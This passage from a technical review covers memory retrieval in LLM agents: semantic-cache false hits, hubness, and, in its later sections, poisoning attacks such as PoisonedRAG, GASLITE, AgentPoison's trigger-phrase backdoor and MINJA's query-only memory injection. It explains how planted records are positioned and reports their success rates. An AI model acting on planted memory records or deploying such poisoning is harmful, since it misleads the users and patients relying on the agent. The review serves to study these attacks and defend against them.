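| HippoRAG | 85% | 69% |
| MemOS-Tree | 68% | 27% |
| MemOS-text | 39% | 14% |
| Mem0 | 23% | 17% |

HippoRAG and LiCoMemory both organise memories in layers, but HippoRAG searches once and lost 16 points, while LiCoMemory lets the agent follow up on what it finds and lost about one. Mem0's low scores come largely from the limit of two searches, which the agent exceeded on 79% of questions in the longest histories. Shao and colleagues scored only the answers and the number of searches, so some of the losses may come from the agent using evidence poorly after finding it. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations between two people, HippoRAG and LiCoMemory lost at most 3.2 points with the same 400 sessions.

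Other tests show little or no loss over a limited range. Tavakoli and colleagues used conversations of different lengths and gave four language models the five most similar exchanges for each question. The average score was 0.30 at 100,000 tokens, 0.29 at a million and 0.22 at ten million. Each length had its own conversations and questions, so this isn't a controlled comparison. *BioMem* (2026) controlled for the questions and found that A-MEM's recall rose from 85% to 89% as irrelevant history extended conversations from 23,000 to 48,000 tokens. But that only doubles the history, and MiniLM's results suggest that doubling often has a small effect.

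All of these agent tests added material that was useless for the question. Adding recordings of past tasks can help an agent, because a future task may resemble one of them. In *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents* (2025), an agent retrieved the ten most relevant recordings before starting a new task. When its memory grew from 500 to 10,000 recordings, the agent's success rate on Google Maps tasks rose from 31.7% to 53.7%.

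Shrinking a store to reduce crowding can therefore remove records that would have helped, and merging similar records is risky too. Barman and colleagues replaced groups of nearby image embeddings with their averages, which made the store 62.5% smaller. But as the system learned new categories, its accuracy on earlier ones fell by 39 percentage points instead of 10.

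## When does a memory trigger on the wrong query, and what harm does that do?

False retrieval is most directly harmful in a semantic cache, where every false match becomes a wrong answer. Caches are also convenient to study, because researchers can run the language model on the same query and compare its answer with the stored one.

### Paraphrases and near misses

A cache saves money only if it can match a reworded question to an earlier one. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) give an example from a log of web searches: "Best workout plan for weight loss" and "best workout routine to lose weight" can share an answer, but their similarity is only 0.89. "When does my flight to Oslo leave?" and "When does my flight from Oslo leave?" differ in one word but need different answers. The similarity threshold has to be low enough to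 accept the first pair and high enough to reject the second.

*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains the conflict by comparing embeddings with cryptographic hashes. Changing a single character of a text gives it a completely different hash, so two different texts almost never share one, even if they are paraphrases. Developers train embedding models so that a small change in meaning moves the vector only a little. This lets a cache recognise paraphrases, but it also makes the cache confuse questions that differ in one important detail.

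Correct and wrong matches can overlap almost completely in their similarity scores. *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) compared 45,000 classification prompts with their nearest neighbours in a cache. Matches with a correct stored answer and matches with a wrong one had nearly the same average similarity, 0.84 in one group and 0.85 in the other. The best threshold for an individual entry ranged from 0.71 to 1.0, so no single threshold could suit them all.

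### A lower bound on false hits

Zhang and colleagues also give a minimum for the share of hits that are wrong. Let $h$ be the hit rate, the share of queries that the cache answers, and let $g$ be the share of queries that the stored answer really fits. Then

$$\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{hit}) \ge 1 - \frac{g}{h}.$$

The proof is by counting. Correct hits can't outnumber the queries that the answer fits, so they make up at most $g/h$ of all hits. Suppose a stored answer fits 5% of queries ($g = 0.05$) but the cache returns it for 8% ($h = 0.08$). Out of 1,000 queries, 80 are hits and at most 50 of those are correct, so at least 30 (37.5%) are wrong.

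The same argument applies to a whole cache if $g$ is the share of queries for which the cache holds a correct answer. Schroeder and colleagues built a benchmark of 150,000 real search queries with 54,961 different meanings. The first query with each meaning has no correct answer to reuse, so $g$ is at most 63%. A cache that answered 80% of these queries would get at least 21% of its hits wrong, however good its embeddings were.

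When the hit rate is below $g$, the bound gives no information. If an answer fits 5% of queries and the cache returns it for 4%, all of the hits could be right or all could be wrong. The formula also contains nothing about embeddings, so measurements are needed to show that paraphrases and near misses are hard to separate.

### How often caches are wrong

Schroeder and colleagues tested fixed thresholds and their own system, vCache, on 60,000 chatbot prompts. vCache lets the operator set a limit on errors. They report errors as a share of all queries, so dividing that error rate by the hit rate gives the share of hits that were wrong.

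| Rule | Hit rate | Wrong answers, share of all queries | Wrong answers, share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.99 | 37% | 2.5% | 6.8% |
| Threshold of 0.98 | 53% | 4.1% | 7.7% |
| Threshold of 0.97 | 67% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| vCache, limit of 2% | 41% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| vCache, limit of 3% | 46% | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| vCache, limit of 5% | 54% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

These prompts are unusually easy to cache because the researchers took 3,500 real ones and had a language model write up to 23 paraphrases of each. On the real search queries, a similarity threshold of 0.99 gave wrong answers to 1.7% of all queries. Cui and colleagues found that about 8.6% of queries hit the cache at the same threshold on most of the same data. Together, these figures imply that roughly one hit in five was wrong, even at this threshold.

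With a fixed threshold, errors also became more frequent as the cache filled up, because of the crowding described in the previous section. In a fuller cache, the nearest record is closer to the query whether or not it is the right one, so a threshold that works at first can become too low as the cache grows.

vCache learns a separate rule for each entry. Whenever it sends a query to the language model, it also checks whether the nearest stored answer would have been correct. From these checks it fits a curve that gives the probability $p$ of a correct answer at each level of similarity. If the cache then calls the model with probability $\tau$ and otherwise reuses the stored answer, the chance of a wrong answer is $(1-\tau)(1-p)$. To keep this below a limit $\delta$, it needs

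$$\tau \ge 1 - \frac{\delta}{1-p}.$$

With an error limit of 1%, vCache must call the model 80% of the time when a cached answer is 95% likely to be right, and 50% of the time when it is 98% likely to be right. At 99% or above, it can always reuse the answer. Because each entry has been checked only a few times, vCache uses a pessimistic estimate of $p$.

Cui and colleagues retested these methods on five streams of queries with three error limits each. A fixed threshold of 0.97 stayed within the limit in nine of the 15 cases and reached more than ten times the limit in the worst. vCache stayed within the limit in 14 cases and reached 1.43 times the limit in the other. Query order also mattered. When a stream covered one class of question after another, a threshold calibrated on the first tenth of the stream made 11 to 13 times as many errors as a 1% limit allowed.

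vCache gets few hits in exchange for its safety. With a 1% limit, it answered only 3.5% of the search queries from the cache. An entry needs at least four checks before vCache will reuse it, and on the three shuffled streams, 33% to 64% of decisions involved an entry with fewer. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) also reports a hit rate of at most a few percent, and notes that paraphrases of one question often match different entries, so few entries collect enough checks. Cui and colleagues' own system, Surplus, shares the checks among paraphrases. It answered 6.9% of the search queries from the cache and stayed within the limit in all 15 cases.

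A cache can meet its limit and still give mostly wrong answers, because the limit applies to disagreement with the language model. In a test reported in *Many Steps into One* (2026), the model alone was right only 8% to 38% of the time, and 62% to 92% of the hits from a vCache-style cache were wrong. The cache was mostly repeating the model's mistakes. Cui and colleagues found that human reviewers can be stricter than automatic labels for search queries, so the true error rates for those queries are probably higher than reported.

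If an agent receives thousands of shopping instructions, each for a different item, every stored response is wrong for the next instruction, however similar the wording. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested a cache that generates a new response from the structure that earlier ones share. When only the item details changed, the cache handled over 97% of 10,000 synthetic prompts, and about 2% of its hits were wrong. When the verbs also varied, it handled 84% and made more errors.

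All these errors are accidental. Zhang and colleagues tested deliberate attacks on a cache shared by several users. The adversary could send requests to the cache but not edit it. About 86% of ordinary questions returned an answer that the adversary had caused the cache to store, compared with none without an attack. In a test on an agent's tool calls, the cache returned the entry the adversary intended in 90.6% of cases, and the agent's accuracy fell from 87% to 3%. These rates show how badly similarity matching can fail under attack, but they don't measure how often unrelated questions match by chance.

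### Records that match too many queries

Some records turn up for many unrelated queries. A record's k-occurrence is the number of queries that have it among their $k$ nearest records, and a record with an unusually high k-occurrence is called a hub. If a store has 100,000 records and each query returns ten, a record appears on average once per 10,000 queries, but appearances can be very unevenly distributed.

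To see why, write the squared distance between a query $q$ and a key $x$ in terms of the centre $c$ of the data:

$$\lVert q-x\rVert^2 = \lVert q-c\rVert^2 + \lVert x-c\rVert^2 - 2\,(q-c)\cdot(x-c).$$

The first term is the same for every record, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The second depends only on the record and gives records near the centre the same advantage for every query. The last measures how well the query and the record match. In two or three dimensions, a large store usually has records right next to the query, and records farther away can't outrank them, however central they are. In a thousand dimensions, even the nearest records are far away, and the last term varies between records about as much as the second does.

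The following figures are approximate calculations for an idealised store of 100,000 records, where each query returns ten. Records and queries have 1,000 independent, normally distributed coordinates.

| Squared distance from the centre | Records at least this central | Appearances per 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Half | 0.06 |
| 913 | 1 in 44 | 9 |
| 871 | 1 in 740 | 60 |
| 831 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |

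The average is still one appearance, but a typical record almost never appears, while a few appear hundreds of times. The most central records are only 17% closer to the centre than average, measured by squared distance. Records that never appear are called antihubs, and *GICDM* (2026) shows that both hubs and antihubs become more pronounced as the dimension of such data grows. In an agent's memory, an antihub is a fact that the agent has stored but never retrieves. *scikit-hubness* (2019) reports that hubs have also caused problems outside language models, such as odd music recommendations.

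Most vector stores avoid the worst of this by using cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) measured the skewness of k-occurrence counts, which is zero when the counts are spread symmetrically around their average. For normally distributed data in the highest dimension it tested, scaling all vectors to length 1 reduced the skewness from 11.62 to 0.37.

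Text embeddings are not centred on zero, though. They tend to point in roughly the same direction, so some of the head start remains. If all query embeddings have length 1, a record's average cosine similarity to them equals its cosine similarity to their average, multiplied by the length of that average. Records that point towards the average query therefore have an advantage.

In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) measured natural hubs in 100,000 documents on finance, medicine and science, retrieving ten per query. They selected the 1% of documents that were retrieved most often. The median document in this group appeared for about 11 of every 10,000 queries, and the document at the group's 99th percentile appeared for about 29. If documents were retrieved at random, these figures would be about 4 and 6. Natural hubs therefore exist in this collection, but they are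 far milder than in the idealised store. Pathak and Sharma also found that definitions and overviews were no more likely to be hubs than random documents, although one might expect general texts to match many questions.

Hubs may matter more within a topic than across the whole store. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) calculated how often a vector is closer to the centre of the data than to any other record. This became less common across an entire database as it grew, but within clusters of about 100 vectors it happened more than 74% of the time with cosine similarity, at every database size. A user's notes about flights might form such a cluster, and a note near its centre would come up for most questions about flights.

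### When the model reads irrelevant records

Outside caches, a false match does harm only if the language model uses it. The experiments of Tavakoli, Subedi and their colleagues, described earlier, suggest that a moderate amount of irrelevant text does little damage. Newer models may also be better at ignoring it. In Peng's single run, GPT-4o-mini scored a few points lower when it read the whole conversation instead of retrieved facts, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored no lower. But most of a conversation doesn't resemble the question, so it is easier to ignore than a falsely retrieved record, which does.

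The MemoryDojo agents sometimes acted on the hostile text they retrieved. An ordinary irrelevant record contains no instructions, so agents probably act on accidental matches less often.

### Agents that copy their past

A record of past behaviour is riskier than a stray fact because the agent retrieves it as an example to follow. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more similar a new task was to a stored one, the more similar the agent's output was to the stored output. They call this experience-following. An agent with a close match therefore behaves somewhat like a cache, which returns the stored answer unchanged.

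Xiong and colleagues tested one agent that wrote code to answer questions about health records, one that planned a car's path, and one that classified attacks on networked devices. Each started with 100 or 180 records and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. All three used GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments. The researchers compared four rules for what to store.

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
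|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every completed task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model judged successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that matched the known correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The health agent had 2,411 records to learn from when it stored everything, but it did worse than with its original 100. Keeping only correct results more than doubled its accuracy. That rule stands in for a careful human reviewer and would be expensive to apply in practice. Using a language model to judge the results instead worked well for the health agent, but the driving agent did worse than with no new records.

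A simple calculation shows how mistakes can accumulate. Suppose an agent goes wrong on its own with probability $e$, and otherwise copies a mistake in the retrieved record with probability $r$. If a share $m$ of the records are wrong, its total error rate is

$$e + (1-e)\,r\,m.$$

When the agent stores everything, $m$ moves towards the error rate, which therefore settles at $e/(1-(1-e)r)$. With $e$ at 10%, the error rate settles at 18% if the agent copies half of the mistakes it retrieves and 53% if it copies 90%. A filter that rejects 80% of wrong records but keeps all the correct ones would bring the 53% down to about 12%. The numbers are invented, but they show why an imperfect filter can greatly reduce errors.

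Xiong and colleagues looked for this error propagation directly in the driving agent. They compared each memory with a version in which the same retrieved records contained the correct path instead of the agent's own. The two versions differed from the start, and the gap grew over successive tasks when the agent stored everything or relied on the language model's judgement, but gradually closed with the strict rule.

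A correct record can also be a bad example, because a similar task may need a different solution. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay, and it is the agent's equivalent of a false cache hit. They removed records that had been retrieved several times for tasks that went badly. The removed records were about as similar to new health questions as the remaining ones, but led to much less similar outputs. With a strict judge of success, removing them raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. With the language model as judge, removal lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, presumably because it discarded good examples.

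Deleting a bad record may not be enough if the agent has already acted on it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied agents that turn their experience into general rules. A faulty rule influences what the agent does, and the agent may later infer the same rule again from the record of those actions. The evidence for this loop is an association between old and new faulty rules, which doesn't prove that one caused the other. The cost of keeping rules is clearer. The researchers let agents write rules for each task and either discarded them after use or stored them for later tasks. After ten rounds of practice, these were the failure rates on new tasks:

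| Model and type of task | Rules discarded | Rules stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 45% | 73% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 54% | 66% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 4% | 7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 46% | 53% |

Qwen3-Coder-Next, the newer and stronger model, lost far fewer points than Llama-4-Scout. But its failures on household tasks nearly doubled, a larger relative increase than Llama's, so the smaller point loss doesn't clearly show that bad rules affected it less.

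Other results from the same experiments suggest that whether memory helps can depend on the model's strength. With Llama, the success rate on household tasks fell from 29% under ReAct, an agent design without long-term memory, to 7% under ExpeL, an established method that stores lessons from past attempts. With Qwen, it rose from 70% to 88%. However, each model wrote its own lessons, so Qwen, the stronger model, may have done better because its lessons contained fewer mistakes, rather than because it recognised bad lessons more readily.

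## Why can a few planted records dominate retrieval?

The poison rate, the share of a store's records that an adversary planted, is a poor measure of risk because similarity searches don't pick records at random. They rank records by closeness to the query, and the adversary, who writes the planted texts, can strongly influence which queries those texts are close to. If searches did pick at random, and each returned five records from a store of 2.7 million with five planted, only about one search in 100,000 would return a planted record.

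Under top-k retrieval, a planted record reaches the model if it is closer to the query than the k-th closest genuine record. Suppose a traveller's store holds 3,000 notes, only three of them about food, and each search returns three. A planted note about food then only has to outrank one of those three to be retrieved when the traveller orders a meal. The other 2,997 notes lower the poison rate to 0.03% but don't make the planted note any harder to retrieve.

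A larger store does make the adversary's task a little harder. Under Barman and colleagues' rule for a neighbourhood with local dimension $d$, the distance $r_k$ from a query to the k-th closest of $n$ records satisfies

$$r_k \propto \left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d}.$$

With their local estimate of 10.6 dimensions for BGE-large, having ten times as many genuine records shortens this distance by about 20%. The poison rate falls by 90%, but a planted record only has to be about a fifth closer than before. This assumes the new records cover the same mix of subjects as the old ones. A thousand new notes all about food would have a much larger effect.

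Published attacks put records next to one question, near the centre of many questions, or in a region that ordinary questions don't reach.

### Next to one question

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) assumed that the adversary knows a question in advance and wants the model to give a particular wrong answer. They planted five texts for each question in collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million genuine texts, and each search returned five texts. Google's PaLM 2 gave the adversary's answer to 97%, 99% and 91%, respectively, of the 100 questions for each collection. Without the planted texts, it had answered between 70% and 83% correctly. The adversary in these tests had no access to the store's contents, the embedding model or the language model.

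Zou and colleagues also tested texts suited only to retrieval or only to persuading the model. The table shows their results for Natural Questions, the smallest collection, and HotpotQA, the mid-sized one.

| Planted texts | Natural Questions: share of results that were planted | Natural Questions: attack success | HotpotQA: share of results that were planted | HotpotQA: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
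| Match the question but contain no answer | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% |
| Argue for the wrong answer, with no special effort to match the question | 48% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Both | 96% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

The middle row shows how little an attacker has to manipulate the geometry. A text that argues for a wrong answer is about the same subject as the question, so its embedding is already close to the question's. On HotpotQA, such texts took nearly every place in the results without further adjustment. The search was working as designed, since the texts were relevant even though they were false.

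The main limitation is that the adversary has to anticipate the question. The questions were also short and factual, with a single correct answer, whereas an agent's user may ask for the same thing in many different ways.

### Near the centre of many questions

A single planted hub can be retrieved for many different queries. Zhong, Huang and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) that a small number of planted passages could appear in the results for a broad range of queries, including queries that were not used to create the passages and some from other fields, such as finance.

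The geometry resembles that of natural hubs. Take a large set of queries whose embeddings have length 1, and let $c$ be the average cosine similarity between two of them. The squared length of their average $\bar q$ is then about $c$, and the average similarity between the queries and the direction of $\bar q$ is

$$\lVert \bar q \rVert \approx \sqrt{c}.$$

Because $\sqrt{c}$ is larger than $c$ for any $c$ between 0 and 1, the centre is closer to a typical query than the queries are to each other. If the queries have an average similarity of 0.6, a record at the centre has an average similarity of 0.77 to them. If the queries are on unrelated subjects and average only 0.1, the central record averages only 0.32, and almost any relevant record will outrank it.

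A hub can capture more queries when the genuine matches are less similar to those queries. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, studied searches that use a caption to find an image. In the embedding model ImageBind, two captions have an average similarity of 0.219. By the formula, the similarity between captions and their centre should be about 0.47, and the researchers measured 0.454. But a caption and its correct image have an average similarity of only 0.311, because ImageBind keeps images and texts in somewhat separate regions. A planted image had an average similarity of 0.392 to the captions, so it was closer to a typical caption than the correct image was. One such image ranked first for 21,136 of 25,000 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub.

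Hubs are weaker when queries and records are of the same kind, as they are in an agent's text memory, because genuine matches are much closer to the query. When Zhang, Suya and colleagues used images to search for other images with ImageBind, a planted image ranked first for only 5.5% of queries. It still appeared in the top ten for 88%, but the store they searched contained only 200 genuine images.

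*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) reports the most thorough test on text, using nine embedding models and a collection of 8.8 million web passages. The adversary had the embedding model's weights and a sample of typical queries but could not read the collection. When the attack targeted queries on every subject, a single planted passage never appeared in the top ten results. With 100 planted passages, at least one appeared in the top ten for 5% to 20% of queries on most models.

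Covering one topic was far easier. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight topics, gave the adversary half of the queries on each, and tested the attack on the other half. On six of the nine models, planting ten passages put at least one in the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries, averaged over the topics. On all nine, a planted passage nearly always reached the top 100.

Planted passages can appear often in search results even when the poison rate is low. In a simulated product search, Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and wrote ten passages promoting it, adapted to the embedding model. They added these to a web collection that already had about 115,000 passages mentioning the iPhone or related terms. The invented brand appeared in the top ten for 76% of new queries from phone buyers, and the iPhone for 75%. Ten copies of the same advertisement without the adaptation never appeared.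 Since both sets had ten passages, the difference came from their position in the embedding space rather than their number.

They also added ten passages to the text of the seven Harry Potter books in Open WebUI, a chat application with document search. The application retrieved a planted passage for 65% of 20 questions about the character, and the answers from GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, turned negative for 35% of the questions. The researchers had made the passages for a different collection and different questions, and the application had split and recombined the text before storing it.

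Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, a paper mostly by Cisco employees, that 20% to 50% or more of queries retrieve a planted hub, compared with 2% to 5% for any given normal document. Their figure for normal documents can hold only in a small store, since the average was 0.01% in the earlier example of 100,000 records. They also distinguish hubs for all subjects from hubs for one subject, which don't stand out in statistics for the whole store.

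The image experiments show how selective a topic hub can be. Zhang, Suya and colleagues grouped captions by closeness in the embedding space and made a hub for each group. These hubs ranked first for all the captions in their own group and reached the top ten for 18% of the others. Hubs made for captions that merely shared a word reached the top ten for only 62% of those captions and under 1% of the rest. Captions with a word in common can be far apart in meaning, so one record can't be close to all of them.

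### Away from ordinary questions

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) combined planted records with a rare phrase in the user's request. The phrase moves the request's embedding into a region that contains the planted records and where ordinary requests seldom fall. The records nearest to the request are then almost all planted, even if the store holds thousands of genuine ones elsewhere. Without the phrase, the request stays among the genuine records and the agent behaves normally, because the planted records are antihubs for ordinary requests, meaning that they are rarely or never among the nearest neighbours.

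The researchers tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent, each with two language models and two types of embedding model, for a total of 12 combinations. They counted a retrieval as successful only if every record returned was planted. By that definition, the average success rate was 82% in their summary and 81% in their detailed results. The attack had its intended final effect, such as a collision, in 63% of cases. The average "attack success rate" of more than 80% in their abstract matches the retrieval rate, not this 63%.

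Chen and colleagues' headline poison rate of below 0.1% is correct for the driving agent (20 planted records in a store of 23,000) and the question-answering agent (4 in 10,000), but the health agent's rate was 0.29% (2 in 700). They also report an average loss of 0.74% on ordinary requests, though individual combinations ranged from a loss of four percentage points to a gain of just over three.

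The 63% end-to-end rate may include failures that the planted records didn't cause. In one setup, the health agent retrieved only planted records every time and took the adversary's chosen action in 21.5% of cases, yet the end-to-end rate was 65.6%. Chen and colleagues also ran a weaker attack for comparison. With GPT-3.5 and one type of embedding model, agents under this attack retrieved only planted records for 9% to 40% of requests, but the end-to-end rate was still 38% to 46%. The main results give no end-to-end rate for agents without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the 63% the planted records caused.

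This attack requires more of the adversary than the others. Chen and colleagues assumed that the adversary could write to the store and had the embedding model's weights, although the phrases often worked with other embedding models. The phrase must also appear in the user's request, so an adversary who can't influence what users type gains nothing by planting records that are retrieved only when the phrase is present.

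### Among records of past tasks

An agent's store of past tasks may be more vulnerable to poisoning than an encyclopedia, because many of the agent's queries resemble each other. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) tested a data-analysis agent whose memory held 100 genuine records and 10 planted ones. The planted records described common tasks, such as cleaning data, but recommended unsafe shortcuts. Over 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (48%) were planted, compared with about four expected from random selection.

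The agent combined the results of a vector search and a keyword search, so a planted record could appear by ranking highly in either one.

Srivastava and He wrote both the records and the test requests by hand, and the store was tiny, so the 48% shows that this can happen but not how often it would happen in real agents. They also claim in their abstract that the agent adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but they measured only retrieval and give no rate of adoption. Some effect on behavior is plausible given the experience-following that Xiong and colleagues found, although the MemoryDojo agents ignored most of the hostile texts they retrieved.

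Across these experiments, the poison rate is no guide to how often planted records come back.

| Experiment | Planted and genuine records | Poison rate | Results of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, one question | 5 and 2.7 million | 0.0002% | 96% of retrieved texts were planted |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif, one topic | 10 and 8.8 million | 0.0001% | A planted text in the top ten for most queries, on six of nine models |
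| Ben-Tov and Sharif, all topics | 100 and 8.8 million | 0.001% | A planted text in the top ten for 5% to 20% of queries, on most models |
| Chen and colleagues, driving agent | 20 in a store of 23,000 | 0.09% | Nothing but planted records for 78% to 84% of requests with the phrase |
| Srivastava and He | 10 and 100 | 9% | 48% of retrieved records were planted |

The poison rate in Srivastava and He's study was almost 50,000 times that in Zou and colleagues' study, but planted records made up only half as large a share of the results. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's study, ten times as many planted passages were less effective because the queries were more varied. The share of an agent's actual queries that return a planted record would be a more useful measure, but unlike the poison rate, it requires a realistic sample of those queries.

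### Planted records and spurious states

A planted hub, which is moderately similar to many queries, resembles a spurious mixture in a Hopfield network, which partly matches several stored patterns. Both are retrieved for cues that should retrieve something else.

However, the mixture has no record to delete, because nobody stored it. A planted hub is an ordinary row in the store, so an operator can delete it without affecting any other record, but identifying it is difficult.

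Unlike a spurious mixture state, which consists of parts of genuine memories, a planted record can contain whatever the adversary wrote. The remedies for spurious states also don't work against planted records. A sharper energy function helps a dense associative memory separate its patterns, but sharper weighting in a vector store only gives more weight to the closest record, even if an adversary planted it.

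Records that depend on a rare phrase are more like a genuine memory that is far from all the others and has its own basin than like spurious states. The phrase moves the cue into that basin.

### How well the results hold up

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated 13 attacks under shared conditions, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. On five standard collections of questions, the version of PoisonedRAG that doesn't need access to the embedding model succeeded in 62% to 91% of cases. On Natural Questions, planted texts made up 96% of the results, as in the original study, but the attack succeeded in 62% of cases instead of 97%. The difference in success therefore arose after retrieval. They attribute it to the change of language model, though they also used different questions.

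The attacks that rely on a phrase aimed to make the model refuse to answer, and they had mixed success. With the AgentPoison method, planted texts made up all the retrieved results on all five collections. The model then refused at least 99% of the time on four of them, but never on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Two other methods of this type succeeded at most 35% of the time, well below the rates in their original papers.

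Zhang, Xin and colleagues found all three embedding models they tested vulnerable, but other evidence suggests that the choice of model matters more for hubs than for attacks on one question. When Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked single, known queries, a planted passage ranked first every time on all nine of their models. Their results for attacks on topics varied widely between models. Contriever was the most vulnerable, with a single planted passage reaching the top ten for every query on a topic. It is the default in both *PoisonedRAG* and the benchmark, so the hub results in studies that use it probably overstate the risk for other models. However, a small version of Qwen3 Embedding, a more recent model, was about as vulnerable to topic hubs as the average of the original nine.

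Both groups found that stores are more vulnerable when they rank records by dot product instead of cosine similarity. Unlike cosine similarity, the dot product depends on length, so a long vector gets a high score in many directions. For a query of length 1, a record of length 3 with a cosine of 0.4 scores 1.2 and outranks a record of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9. Among models that use cosine similarity, Ben-Tov and Sharif found that topic hubs tended to work better on those that give even random texts similar embeddings. When the queries all lie in a narrow range of directions, a few records can cover more of them. The finding is a correlation across a handful of models and doesn't establish the cause.

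The success of these attacks also depends on how and when an application searches. The attacks in the benchmark became less effective when the software rewrote each question to reflect the earlier conversation, because the rewritten query was less similar to the texts planted for the original question. They were also less effective against systems that search only when the model seems to need outside information. But agents that retrieve past solutions remained highly vulnerable.

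All ten language models in the benchmark's main comparison were substantially vulnerable, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted much better than the rest. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be better at noticing suspicious texts. MemoryDojo has more recent results from GPT-5.6 Luna, but the hostile texts in that test gave instructions instead of false answers, so the rates are not directly comparable. Attack methods are also changing, and *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) concerns stronger attacks on systems with a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the search results before the language model reads them.

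An attack's success depends most on what else the store contains. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG works only if the retrieved results include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues added more texts with correct answers to Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11%, and it fell to 3% when they added even more.

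## Do genuine memories protect against planted ones?

Adding correct texts to a collection sharply reduced PoisonedRAG's success, so genuine records can compete with planted ones. The forgetting experiments also suggest this, because if new records push old ones out of the search results, a growing store of genuine memories should eventually push out a planted one too. But two studies of the same attack on agents seem to disagree about how strong this protection is.

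### An attack through ordinary use

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, studied agents that reuse past tasks as examples and share one memory across users. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user who can't edit the memory or change other users' requests. The attacker sends misleading requests that cause the agent to produce and store bad records, such as ones that treat patient A as patient B. When another user later asks about patient A, the agent may retrieve and follow these records and answer with patient B's data.

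The researchers tested three agents. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records from two databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. RAP shops on a simulated website with 1.18 million products. The third agent, which the researchers built, answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. For each combination of agent, dataset and model, they chose nine victim-target pairs. Depending on the dataset, the goal was to make the agent confuse two patients, two drugs or two products, or give a wrong answer whenever a certain term appeared in a question.

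For each pair, the adversary made 15 requests (10 for MMLU), mixed in random order with 50 ordinary ones (30 for MMLU). The injection rate below is the share of the adversary's requests for which the agent produced the intended misleading reasoning. The attack success rate is the share of later requests about the victim for which it did so again.

| Agent and data | Model | Injection | Attack success |
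|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, patients in MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, drugs in eICU | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, web shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, web shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

Injection success averaged 98.2%, and attack success averaged 76.8%. Individual pairs varied widely, from 30% to 100% in the last row, where each pair had only ten test questions.

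The stores in these tests were small. EHRAgent started with four records and the other agents with none. Even if each of the adversary's requests left only one record, about a fifth of EHRAgent's store was planted. The planted records also displaced genuine ones on MMLU questions unrelated to the attack, where only about 3.2 of the five retrieved examples were genuine. The agent's accuracy on these questions fell by 10 percentage points. When the researchers let it retrieve eight examples, the loss shrank to 4.4 points.

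### Adding ordinary records

To see whether a fuller store would resist the attack, Dong and colleagues varied the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100 and kept the number of misleading ones fixed. These are the attack success rates, averaged over three pairs per dataset:

| Ordinary requests | Patients in MIMIC-III | Drugs in eICU | Web shopping (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.9% | 95.6% | 98.9% |
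| 50 | 61.1% | 87.8% | 97.8% |
| 75 | 44.4% | 82.2% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 31.1% | 88.9% | 97.8% |

On MIMIC-III, four times as many ordinary requests cut the attack's success by more than half. The injection rate also fell, from 100% to 82.2%, but this explains only a small part of the decline. On eICU, the drop from 95.6% to 88.9% is six answers out of 90, which could be chance. In web shopping, the extra records made practically no difference.

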